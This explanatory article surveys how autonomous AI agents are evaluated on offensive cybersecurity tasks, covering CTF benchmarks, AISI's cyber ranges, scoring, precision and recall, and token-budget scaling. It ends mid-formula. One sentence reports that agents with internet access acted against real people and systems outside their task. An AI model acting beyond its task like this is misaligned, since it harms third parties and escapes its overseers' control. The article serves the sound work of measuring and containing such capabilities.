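# Evaluating Autonomous AI Agents on Offensive Cybersecurity Tasks: Interaction Limits, Model Choice and Reporting

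## What happens when an AI agent is given a hacking test?

An offensive cybersecurity evaluation measures how well an AI agent can find and exploit weaknesses in a computer system without human help. The agent is a large language model, a program that reads and writes text, running in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as a computer command, sees the result and chooses again. The evaluator supplies a target, usually a system built for the test, and a goal that a program can check. The most common format is the capture-the-flag (CTF) task, in which the agent must exploit one or more weaknesses to obtain a secret string called the flag. A cyber range is a larger test that uses a simulated network, where an attack takes many connected steps.

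Whether an agent passes depends on its skill and on settings the evaluator fixes in advance, especially how long the agent may work and which language model it uses. These settings differ widely between published tests, so the same percentage score can reflect different levels of skill.

AI laboratories use the results to judge what a new model could do if misused and how tightly to restrict it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has set GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of cyber requests from accounts it considers high-risk. Outside evaluators use the results to compare a model with its predecessor. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on the easiest grade of tasks against real software and hardware rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra, while neither model solved a task of the highest grade.

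The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a state body that tests advanced models, tracks the rate of progress in AI cyber capability to help governments prepare, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* It also works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises businesses. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience after two OpenAI models solved AISI's hardest range in December 2026. Defenders also run agents themselves. In one exercise that AISI describes, a model used under £150 in usage fees to find a five-step attack path through a cloud misconfiguration, which routine review would probably have missed.

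Red-teaming means attacking a system to test it, and with language models the term has two uses. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security*, distinguish using models to attack other systems, which is the subject here, from attacking the models themselves. Testers who attack a model may try to talk it out of its refusals, which is called jailbreaking. In one such set of tests on cyber misuse, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates measure how firmly a model refuses, but they don't measure what it could do to a vulnerable server if it complied. Evaluators who want to measure ability may therefore disable the safeguards, as in the tests behind AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

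### The main families of test

The early tests were collections of puzzles from human competitions. InterCode-CTF, which grew out of the general interactive coding framework in *InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023), consists of 100 tasks from picoCTF, a contest for high-school students. GPT-4 solved 40 of them at the time, according to *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026). *NYU CTF Bench* (2024) moved up to university level, with 200 challenges from New York University's annual competition. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) took 40 professional-level tasks from four competitions and graded each by how long the first human team took to solve it, from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Without hints, none of the eight models tested solved a task that had taken the first team longer than 11 minutes.

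Two other collections came closer to the flaws that attackers meet in practice. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 web applications rebuilt with real, publicly catalogued vulnerabilities of critical severity, and the best agents tested exploited up to 13% of them. By February 2026, OpenAI reported 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex on the benchmark's first version (listed in *CyberEvolver*, 2026), though auditors had by then found problems in that version's grading. The other collection, a set of 104 tasks, came from XBOW, a company that sells AI hacking software. In *XBOW validation benchmarks*, Waisman (2024) recalls struggling, as a head of security, to tell which vendors' claims were true. XBOW commissioned the tasks from penetration-testing firms, which attack clients' systems with permission, and then published them so that others could compare products.

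Cyber ranges are the newest family of tests, and the one where frontier capabilities are improving fastest. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that ranges are built because even an expert-level CTF tests specific skills in isolation, whereas a real attack chains dozens of steps across many machines. AISI's range The Last Ones has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range as of December, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, whereas two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, did so in every completed run. Academic groups have begun to build ranges in larger numbers, including the open infrastructure of *AgentCyberRange*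 (2026) and the 1,148 range instances of *RangeFactory* (2026).

### One attempt, from task statement to score

An attempt begins with a task statement. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) describes how each InterCode-CTF challenge has a file containing a description and the correct flag. The software turns the description into an opening prompt, lists any supplied files and keeps the flag for the grader. Cybench tasks often include a server that the agent can reach only over a network, and a copy of its source code. The copy contains a dummy flag, so reading the code is not enough to solve the task.

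In CVE-Bench, the agent receives the address of a web application and a list of eight outcomes, such as logging in as the administrator or making the site unresponsive. It succeeds by achieving any one of them, rather than by finding a flag. Zhu and colleagues run each task in a one-day setting, where the agent is given the published description of the vulnerability, and a zero-day setting, where it has to discover the vulnerability unaided.

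The agent works inside a sandbox, an environment that isolates its actions from the outside world. Most evaluators use containers, lightweight packages of an operating system's files and tools that a tester can reset to the same state before every attempt. Cybench gives the agent a container with Kali Linux, an operating system for security work, and puts the target servers in separate containers on a shared private network. Isolation protects third parties as well as the test results. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that agents with internet access had, in a small number of runs, acted against real people and systems outside their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened internet access and added live monitoring before it resumed most of the work.

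Then the loop starts. The language model that makes the decisions is the backbone model. The software around it, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control loop, is the scaffold, which some researchers call a harness. One response of the model, together with the tool results it receives, makes a turn; other names for a turn are round, iteration and step. Zhang and colleagues write each turn *t* as three operations:

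- Act: rₜ, aₜ = Act(mₜ). The model reads the memory m and writes a response r, which contains an action a.
- Execute: sₜ, oₜ = Execute(sₜ₋₁, aₜ). The scaffold carries out the action, which changes the state s of the sandbox and returns an observation o, such as the text a command prints.
- Update: mₜ₊₁ = Update(mₜ, rₜ, oₜ). The scaffold adds the response and the observation to the memory, and the next turn begins.

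An agent's designers choose what its memory holds. Models read and write text in tokens, each about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one, and providers charge by the token. The number of tokens a model can take in at once is limited, and this limit is called its context window. The original Cybench agent stayed far below the limit by keeping only the opening prompt and the last three turns, so by turn 20 it had lost the text of turn 10 unless it had copied the important parts into its own notes. Agents on long runs now more often rely on compaction, which shortens the earlier history to make room. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), once the running text passes 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaces older turns with a summary written by the model.

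The agent submits a flag when it believes it has found the right one. Scaffolds differ in what happens after a wrong answer. In Cybench, an answer ends the attempt. In the InterCode setup of *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026), the agent has one tool for running commands and another for submitting flags, and after a wrong flag it may refine its approach or stop. McFadyen and colleagues allow up to 999 submissions in their main experiments. The same task is easier for an agent that can guess many times and learn which guesses are wrong than for an agent with a single guess.

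An attempt normally scores 1 for success and 0 for anything else, and the success rate is the share of attempts that score 1. Longer tests may add partial credit to show progress that a score of 0 doesn't record. AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts but completed an average of 22 of its 32 steps.

### How an attempt ends

An agent's attempt can end in several ways besides success. In *CTFExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026), a test that gives the agent 40 web targets at once, work on a target stops when the agent finds the flag, the scaffold reaches its limit on successive agents, the budget runs out, or a give-up rule applies. The model can give up, or the scaffold can end the attempt for it. The CTFExplorer scaffold marks a target as a dead end if a set number of tries yields no serious finding, and McFadyen and colleagues stop an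 attempt after three consecutive submissions that amount to the same answer.

A run can also end in two ways that have little to do with hacking skill. A refusal occurs when the model or its provider declines the task. Among the eight models in the Cybench study, only Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused on ethical grounds. A fault is a breakdown in the test equipment. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) describes one on Zero Energy, where GPT-6 Astra solved 11 runs and an infrastructure problem halted the twelfth. AISI's phrase "every completed run" excludes that run. Counting it as a failure would have lowered the success rate from 100% to 92%.

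Evaluators cap each attempt with a budget of turns, tokens, money or time, and these budgets vary widely. Cybench allowed 15 turns in its main experiment, while *RangeFactory* allows 300 turns and one hour. AISI limits its shorter tasks to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over the years, but gives agents up to 100 million tokens on its ranges.

An invented example, an illustration and not a record of any real run, shows what a cap does to a score:

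| Turns | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| 1–10 | Reads the task statement and the supplied files |
| 11–26 | Pursues a mistaken idea about where the weakness lies |
| 27–33 | Drops the idea after an unexpected result and forms a better one |
| 34–39 | Tests the better idea and obtains the flag |
| 40 | Submits the flag, which is correct |

Under a 50-turn cap this attempt scores 1. Under a 30-turn cap the scaffold stops the agent after turn 30, when it has already abandoned its mistake, and the attempt scores 0. The model, the task and the first 30 turns are the same in both cases. In general, if an attempt would succeed at turn T and the cap is B, the score is 1 when T ≤ B and 0 otherwise. The evaluator who set the lower cap cannot tell from the score whether the agent was ten turns from the flag or would never have found it. (The example assumes that the agent behaves the same way under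 either cap. An agent that knows how many turns remain might hurry.)

Repeating the calculation for every value of B, over many attempts, gives a capability curve, which plots the success rate against the budget allowed. A single published score is one point on such a curve. McFadyen and colleagues found that success rates on cyber tasks rose with larger budgets.

Repetition changes the number too. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so an agent can fail a task in the morning and solve it in the afternoon with no change to any setting. Evaluators write pass@1 for the chance that one attempt succeeds, and pass@k for the chance that at least one of k attempts does. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

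pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, which suggests a pass@1 of about 30%. If attempts are independent, its pass@5, the chance of at least one success in five attempts, would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. The 13% that Zhu and colleagues reported on CVE-Bench is a success rate over five attempts, whereas the main Cybench results give each model one attempt, so the two benchmarks' headline scores would not be comparable even if their tasks were equally hard.

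## How are the tests built, and what counts as a discovery?

An agent gets credit only for what the grader can recognise. If a designer hides one flag behind one weakness and the system also has three other weaknesses, an agent that finds only those three scores nothing, although a company would want to hear about all of them. To interpret a success rate, a reader therefore needs to know how many targets the agent faced, whether the designers planted the weaknesses, how much of an attack the agent had to carry out, and what the grader accepted as proof.

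### What the grader accepts as proof

Flags are popular because checking one only takes a comparison of two strings. A program can do this for thousands of attempts, and nobody has to argue about the outcome. A flag is also fairly strong evidence, since an agent normally has to break into the target to read it. (Agents sometimes reach a flag by a way the designers didn't intend, so some researchers trace how the agent got it.)

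However, a flag gives no credit for partial progress. Milestones give credit for intermediate steps, as on AISI's range The Last Ones. *From Assistant to Agent* (2026) uses milestones on 20 smaller tasks with publicly known vulnerabilities. Each task has its own reference milestones, which the researchers map onto five phases, from discovering the target to verifying the result. They can then report the phase in which an attempt failed, alongside pass@1 and pass@3. But milestones usually follow one known route, and an agent that gets in by a different route may pass few of them.

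Some evaluators instead score written findings, which describe the weaknesses an agent reports. These are close to what a human penetration tester gives a client, but they are much harder to grade. A judge has to decide whether each finding is real, and simply counting findings rewards agents that report a lot. The judge can be a security expert or another language model. A model is cheaper, but its mistakes affect the score.

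Two measures describe how well a set of submissions matches the truth:

- precision = correct submissions / all submissions
- recall = correct submissions / everything there was to find

An agent that submits every suspicion may have high recall but low precision, and a cautious agent may have the opposite. A grader can measure precision by checking only what the agent submitted, but measuring recall also requires a complete list of what the agent could have found. The designer of a test with planted vulnerabilities has such a list, but nobody has one for a real company's network.

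### Forty targets in one environment

In most CTF benchmarks, the agent faces a single service and can assume that it is vulnerable, which is a large hint. CTFExplorer removes part of this hint by giving the agent many services at once, without telling it what they are or where their weaknesses lie. *CyberExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026), the February version of the paper on this test, used 40 web challenges from human competitions and existing collections, all running on one virtual machine.

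The scaffold starts with a network scan and queues every service it finds. Up to seven agents then work on each service, one after another. Each agent has $0.30 to spend, can ask for more up to four times, and leaves notes for the next. Rani and colleagues want the test to stress the choice of targets as well as exploitation. But every service in the queue gets its own allowance, so an agent loses little by pursuing an unpromising one, whereas a human attacker with one working week for all 40 would have to choose among them.

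Each service has one valid flag. A submission that matches it exactly is correct and any other submission is wrong. A service counts as missed if the agent never submits its correct flag, so a service with only a wrong submission appears under both "wrong" and "missed" in these results:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Missed | Precision | Recall | Average turns per service | Average cost per service |
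|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 1 | 31 | 90% | 22.5% | 47 | $4.52 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9 | 2 | 31 | 82% | 22.5% | 72 | $0.66 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 4 | 34 | 60% | 15% | 101 | $1.40 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 5 | 3 | 35 | 62.5% | 12.5% | 563 | $1.23 |
| Qwen 3 | 3 | 14 | 37 | 18% | 7.5% | 675 | $1.23 |

Even the best models missed more than three quarters of the flags. Qwen 3 submitted the most flags, but 14 of its 17 were wrong. A benchmark that ignores wrong submissions would put Qwen 3 only two flags behind DeepSeek V3, and would not show the hours a security team might lose on false alarms.

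Rani and colleagues have since revised the paper and retitled it *CTFExplorer*. The current version covers six models. Gemini 3 Pro has 11 correct flags and two wrong ones, and GPT-5.2 has seven correct and none wrong. These counts come from the main results table, because some precision and efficiency figures differ between the text and the tables. GPT-5.2's precision is 60% in the earlier version and 100% in the current one, so any citation of the benchmark needs to specify the version.

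The February version also counts written findings. After each agent stops, a separate model reads the agent's logs, lists the weaknesses the agent seems to have discovered and rates their severity. Claude Opus 4.5 produced 536 findings and Gemini 3 Pro 17, although both obtained nine correct flags. Opus may have gathered far more information about the targets it failed to break, but the counts don't establish this, because 157 of its findings were informational and the whole list is one model's interpretation of another model's logs. Rani and colleagues caution that such findings indicate reconnaissance rather than definite exploitation.

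Their paper includes an example of one model misjudging another's work. The scaffold has a critic, a model that intervenes when an agent seems stuck. In one attempt, the critic dismissed a flag as a hallucination after the flag checker had already accepted it. The exact match showed that the flag was correct, but written findings often have no equally reliable check.

The researchers also tried milestones on a separate practice machine with a published solution. None of the three models they compared completed the solution, but the milestones still distinguished them. Claude Opus 4.5 followed the solution furthest, and Qwen 3 never gained the abilities the later steps required.

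### What "solved" means in the budget appendix

An appendix to the February version varies how much each agent may spend and how many agents may work on a service:

| Allowance per agent | Maximum agents | GPT-5.2: services "solved" | GPT-5.2: average cost | Claude Opus 4.5: services "solved" | Claude Opus 4.5: average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.15 | 10 | 25 of 40 | $1.90 | 10 of 40 | $4.58 |
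| $0.30 | 7 | 22 of 40 | $1.40 | 10 of 40 | $4.52 |
| $1.00 | 4 | 24 of 40 | $1.70 | 15 of 40 | $5.51 |

Rani and colleagues conclude that larger budgets and more agents don't steadily improve performance, and that extra resources mostly prolong failing attempts. The data can't support that conclusion, chiefly because the appendix never defines "solved". The appendix's middle row has the same agent counts, turns and costs as the main results, so it appears to describe the same runs. Yet GPT-5.2 has 22 solved services there and only six correct flags in the main table. For Claude Opus 4.5, the ten solved services equal its nine correct flags plus one wrong flag.

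DeepSeek V3 makes the mismatch plainer. It averaged 462 turns on solved services, 1,800 on dead ends and 563 overall. If s is the share of services solved, then

462s + 1,800(1 − s) = 563

which gives s ≈ 0.925, or 37 of the 40 services. DeepSeek V3 obtained five correct flags. Whatever "solved" means in this paper, it does not mean that the agent captured the flag.

The comparison also raises the allowance per agent from row to row while lowering the maximum number of agents, so either change could explain a difference in the result. The researchers deliberately let total spending vary, and they leave repeated runs to future work. They also report that dead ends took between 2.6 and 4.6 times as many turns as solved services. Some of this gap arises because an attempt stops as soon as it succeeds.

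### One stage or the whole chain

When an agent misses 31 flags out of 40, the score doesn't show why. For each one, the agent may have overlooked the weakness, or recognised it and failed to exploit it. Stage-level tests divide the work so that evaluators can score each part separately.

*PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) divides a penetration test into six stages: collecting information, gathering possible weaknesses, filtering out those that don't apply, deciding which to attack next, writing an exploit, and revising it after an error. A fixed set of conventional tools performs the first stage, so every model starts from the same information. The models are tested on the other five stages, with 346 tasks in 12 web scenarios and reference answers from security experts. At each stage the model receives the input it needs, so an early mistake doesn't lower its later scores.

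The nine models ranged from GPT-3.5-turbo to Claude 3.7, all well behind the current frontier. They did worst at choosing the next attack and writing exploits, averaging about 0.25 on each. Yang and colleagues also tested complete systems end to end. PentestGPT, designed to work with a human operator, succeeded 39% of the time when a person carried out its instructions and 31% when the researchers automated it. Two fully autonomous agents, PentestAgent and VulnBot, succeeded 3% and 6% of the time.

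Multiplying the stage scores is a poor way to predict the result of a whole attack. Two stages at 0.25 would give about 6%, before counting the others, and automated PentestGPT did five times better than that. The stage scores are averages over nine models of very different strength, and they measure agreement with expert answers, not the chance of success. A complete system can also try another weakness when one fails. Stage scores help show where the difficulty lies, but measuring how often the stages work together takes an end-to-end run.

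*Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler division. In the reconnaissance phase, the agent examines a web application and has to identify the vulnerability by its entry in the public catalogue. If it fails, the evaluators give it the right answer before the exploitation phase begins. They report the share of vulnerabilities that the agent identified and the share that it exploited once it had the correct identification, whether it found the answer itself or was given it.

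The paper's summary contrasts exploitation success of up to 90% with identification of about 50%. This suggests that agents are good at exploiting weaknesses and poor at finding them. But the two figures come from different conditions. The 90% comes from a setting in which the agents also had a knowledge base of verified exploit templates, and the 50% from a setting without it. The full results for five open-source agents, all driven by Gemini 3 Pro on the same 50 targets, look different:

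| Agent | Identified, no templates | Exploited, no templates | Identified, with templates | Exploited, with templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hexstrike-AI | 54% | 66% | 90% | 90% |
| CyberStrikeAI | 58% | 58% | 86% | 80% |
| RedAmon | 56% | 58% | 86% | 74% |
| Decepticon | 48% | 48% | 88% | 70% |
| NeuroSploit | 52% | 54% | 84% | 62% |

Without templates, the exploitation rate is higher than the identification rate by 12 percentage points for Hexstrike-AI and by two points or less for the other agents. With templates, four of the five agents identify more vulnerabilities than they exploit. The knowledge base affects the results much more than whether the agents are identifying or exploiting vulnerabilities.

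Another of the study's figures better supports separating the phases, because it shows ability that an ordinary end-to-end score misses. Without templates, Yu and colleagues counted 51 cases in which an agent failed to identify a vulnerability but exploited it after being told what it was. Together, the five agents had 142 successful exploits in 250 attempts. If the 51 cases are among those 142, as their place in the paper suggests, a test that stopped after a failed identification would have recorded only 91 successes, or 36% instead of 57%.

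The identification rate depends on naming a catalogue entry, so an agent could locate and understand a flaw but still give the wrong identifier. The measure also doesn't cover uncatalogued flaws. Yu and colleagues suggest that a future version could reveal only the location and general type of the weakness and leave the agent to work out the rest.

### A network with no planted route

All the tests described so far contain weaknesses that somebody planted or already knew about. AISI designed Zero Energy to find out whether a model could succeed when no weakness was guaranteed to exist. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the design went through threat modelling and a security review. The network represents a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI built it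 with SpecterOps, a security firm, and gave the models an objective but no further guidance. The objective was administrative control of the systems in the research part of the network.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Interval estimates are needed to judge how precisely 12 successes in 12 runs measure the true success rate. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Zorz adds that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

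A planted range can show that an agent finds what its designers had in mind. Zero Energy shows that an agent can find something its designers had missed, which is much closer to what worries a real company. Still, AISI attaches several conditions to the result:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results don't reflect public use.
- Automated protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI system was watching for an intrusion or responding to one.
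- A configuration mistake in the range gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, in effect a foothold inside the network.
- The network was small and entirely on the company's own premises, with no real users and none of the old systems that accumulate in most organisations.
- AISI had turned off one of the built-in Windows protections because it worked badly in the simulation, and the machines' security updates dated from before September 2026.
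- The goal was narrow. The models had to recover one administrator credential, not steal data or stay hidden.

The absence of defenders most limits how far the result applies elsewhere. Fifteen hours is a long time for an intruder to experiment on a network that a security team is monitoring, and these runs did not penalise the models for being noticed. The accidental foothold weakens the claim that the models broke in from outside, but it affects the comparison between them less, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed. Other conditions may have held the scores down, and AISI notes that better scaffolding, larger budgets or human guidance could all improve them.

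### Realism, ease of scoring and saturation

When designers plant a weakness, they know a solution exists, so if an agent fails and the test equipment worked, the agent missed it. Without a planted weakness, a failure could mean either that the agent was too weak or that the network had no way in. This doubt remains for any range that no model has solved. AISI could not have resolved it from GPT-5.6 Sol's runs alone, but the Astra models succeeded, which showed that the network had a way in.

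Realistic tests also lack a complete list of right answers. CTFExplorer can report recall, the share of flags found, because its designers know where all 40 are. Nobody knows how many weaknesses Zero Energy contains, so the share that the models found can't be calculated. AISI kept the scoring simple by treating the credential like a flag, which the agent either recovers or doesn't. This is a sensible compromise that lets a program grade an attack whose route no one predicted, although the agent earns no credit for weaknesses it noticed but didn't need.

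Most of the work in such a test goes into building it. According to Constantin, AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and the models solved it the first time AISI tried them. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

Researchers call a test saturated when the best models score at or near the maximum. A saturated test can still show that a new model has at least a certain level of ability, which may be enough for a safety decision. AISI said its results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models had reached "Critical", a threshold in OpenAI's own cyber capability scale. But the success rate can no longer rank the top models or show how much further they could go. Irregular's tests of individual skills have this problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks and 100% on finding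 and exploiting vulnerabilities, against 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those gaps are much smaller than the one on Irregular's easiest grade of realistic tasks, where neither model was close to the maximum.

A test that every model fails can't rank them either. The success rate on Zero Energy therefore shows a large jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra but doesn't measure its size. Success rates no longer distinguish the two Astra models, but time and cost still do, so evaluators can get more use out of a saturated test by reporting those too.

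Another remedy is to rebuild the test with new material. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark for exploiting vulnerabilities. On a version rebuilt from vulnerabilities of the previous three months, the score was 39.0%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company's commentary on the release. The newer vulnerabilities may be harder, or the model may have met the older ones during training, and it's impossible to tell which from the two scores alone. Either way, a security team concerned about recent vulnerabilities would learn more from the 39% than from the 100%. However, scores on the rebuilt version can't be compared with earlier models' scores on the old one unless somebody runs those models on the new version.

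## Do agents find more when they are allowed to work longer?

Agents generally solve more hacking tasks when they are allowed to work longer. Recent language models keep improving with budgets well beyond what most evaluators have allowed, and newer models gain more from the extra budget than older ones. But each further gain takes more tokens than the last, and on some other kinds of work a larger budget adds almost nothing.

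### Raising the cap to 50 million tokens

Until late 2025, evaluators had a good reason to keep budgets small. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), many earlier models stopped improving early in a run. They lost track of their progress, recovered badly from failures and planned poorly over long runs, so larger budgets mostly raised costs without improving results.

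AISI and Irregular tested whether this was still true. Each ran models released before November 2025 and models released that month on a subset of its own private cyber tasks. AISI capped each attempt at 50 million tokens, and Irregular capped each at 1,000 turns. AISI used compaction so that the models could keep track of such long runs, and Irregular used a similar method.

Both older and newer models succeeded more often with a larger token budget, and the newer ones gained more. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, the models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability. At the 50-million limit, an AISI run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, but a full evaluation needs many tasks and several runs of each.

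The 8% is about six tasks, based on the count of 71 tasks in the suite by McFadyen and colleagues, who reuse AISI's cyber data. AISI considers its samples large enough to show that success rises with the budget but too small to estimate the true success rates precisely. It also can't say exactly how much of the gain came from the scaffolds and how much from the models. Models with the same type of scaffold differed in how well they used a large budget, so the model clearly matters, but a different method of compaction might have changed the size of the gains.

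### Reading a capability curve

McFadyen and colleagues run each attempt once, up to the largest budget, and record how many tokens the agent had used when it first succeeded. They can then draw a capability curve without a separate set of runs for every budget. A curve drawn this way can never fall, so the evidence is in how much it rises and at which budgets.

The method also assumes that a smaller cap wouldn't change the agent's behaviour. METR (2026), a research non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, questions this assumption in a review of capability metrics. The low end of a curve taken from long runs could understate what an agent would achieve if it knew it had to be quick, though METR considers the size of this effect unclear.

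On AISI's tasks, the success rate rises roughly with the logarithm of the budget, which means that every doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. If B is the budget, B₀ a starting budget and g the gain per doubling, then

success rate at B = success rate at B₀ + g × log₂(B / B₀)

To show why this could matter for a safety decision, AISI imagines a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. The token budget grows by a factor of 25, or about 4.6 doublings. The success rate rises by 25 percentage points, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. The table applies the formula to these hypothetical figures and contains no measured results.

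| Budget | Success rate | Extra tokens since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5.0% | – |
| 4 million | 10.4% | 2 million |
| 8 million | 15.8% | 4 million |
| 16 million | 21.2% | 8 million |
| 32 million | 26.5% | 16 million |
| 50 million | 30.0% | 18 million |

Doubling the budget from 2 to 4 million tokens adds 5.4 points, as does doubling it from 16 to 32 million, but the second doubling takes eight times as many additional tokens. The formula describes the range that AISI tested and is a poor guide far outside it. It would put the success rate at zero just above 1 million tokens and at 100% near 410 billion, whereas a real curve flattens as it approaches either limit.

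Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (2026), explain the pattern by looking at one task at a time. On a single task, the number of tokens needed for success varies fairly little on a logarithmic scale, so the success rate climbs over a narrow range of budgets. A whole benchmark can still produce a smooth line if the success rates on its tasks climb at different budgets. If one task needs about 1 million tokens, another 2 million, another 4 million and so on, each doubling of the budget lets the agent solve one more task. The slope therefore depends partly on which tasks the designers chose, and a benchmark whose tasks all needed about 5 million tokens would show a sudden jump instead.

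### Where the curves flatten

McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models they compared on AISI's 71 cyber tasks were still improving at the 50-million-token cap. However, they set a low bar for "still improving", which was a gain of at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, measured over the last doubling. Each model made five attempts per task, or 355 in total, so two extra successes between 25 and 50 million tokens were enough to meet it. The result shows that success rates hadn't completely levelled off, but not that another doubling would have changed how anyone judged a model.

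On The Last Ones range, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had stopped improving and seemed unable to get further, while Claude Mythos Preview had probably stopped because it had already completed most of the steps.

The same researchers tested six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, and compared the budget that evaluators typically allow with a larger one:

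| Benchmark | Subject | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
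| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

(The typical budgets for TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro are the upper ends of estimated ranges, and HealthBench has its own point scale.)

HealthBench is the clearest counterexample, since a budget more than 600 times larger made almost no difference. *More compute, more capability*, AISI's July 2026 follow-up to the joint study, suggests that extra work helps most when an agent can check its own results. An agent can run a program or test an exploit and learn from the failure, but a model giving medical advice gets no such signal. The test's stopping rule may also have contributed. Nearly every HealthBench attempt ended because the model kept submitting the same answer, so the models rarely came near the higher cap.

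The two software benchmarks are a weaker counterexample because their typical budgets were already large and the researchers less than doubled them. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on software tasks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The same benchmarks can therefore look sensitive or insensitive to extra tokens, depending on the starting budget.

METR tested this more directly in February 2026, when it measured Claude Opus 4.5 on software tasks using Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. When METR raised the limit from 8 million tokens to 32 million, its preliminary estimate of the length of task the model could complete "barely changed". Yet Opus 4.5 was one of the ten models that met the "still improving" criterion at 50 million tokens on AISI's cyber tasks. The tasks, scaffolds and measures all differed, so the comparison can't show why the results diverged.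 It does show that a model that benefits from longer runs on one kind of work may not benefit on another. AISI cites METR's results as a reason for caution about applying its own findings outside cybersecurity.

### Why newer models gain more

McFadyen and colleagues separately measure three ways a newer model can score higher. It can solve harder tasks (reach), solve the same tasks more consistently (reliability), or use fewer tokens on each task (efficiency). They count a task as within a model's reach if the model solves it in at least two of five attempts.

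The ten models tested on the cyber tasks came out between April 2025 and April 2026. On a task of average difficulty, the researchers' fitted trend implies that the newest model was about 49 percentage points more likely than the oldest to have the task within reach. Its success rate on tasks within reach was about 22 points higher. On the 27 tasks that all ten models could solve, the trend implies that the newest model also needed about 60% fewer output tokens than the oldest.

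A newer model therefore uses less of its budget on tasks its predecessors could already solve and makes better use of a large budget on harder ones. Its cyber curve tends to rise more steeply after its first successes. The rank correlation between release date and steepness was 0.94, where 1 would mean that every newer model had a steeper curve than every older one. A low cap thus tends to hide more of a newer model's ability and make its improvement over its predecessor look smaller than it is.

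AISI found exceptions to this pattern, with newer models doing worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, since each model gets only a few attempts at each task. An evaluator who used only a handful of tasks could easily conclude that a newer model was weaker.

Research by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, also complicates the idea that newer models get more from every token. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (August 2026) reports that the largest useful budget has grown over time, but that the gain per token shows no consistent trend. Performance eventually levelled off in every release period it examined. MIRI and AISI agree that newer models can use larger budgets, but AISI's finding of steeper curves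 may be specific to the tasks it tested.

### Longer tasks need more tokens

AISI's follow-up also compared the tokens that agents need with the time that skilled people need. It used 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, and took the fewest tokens with which any observed agent had solved each one. The relation is approximately a power law. If t is the human time for a task, then

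tokens needed ≈ c × tᵃ

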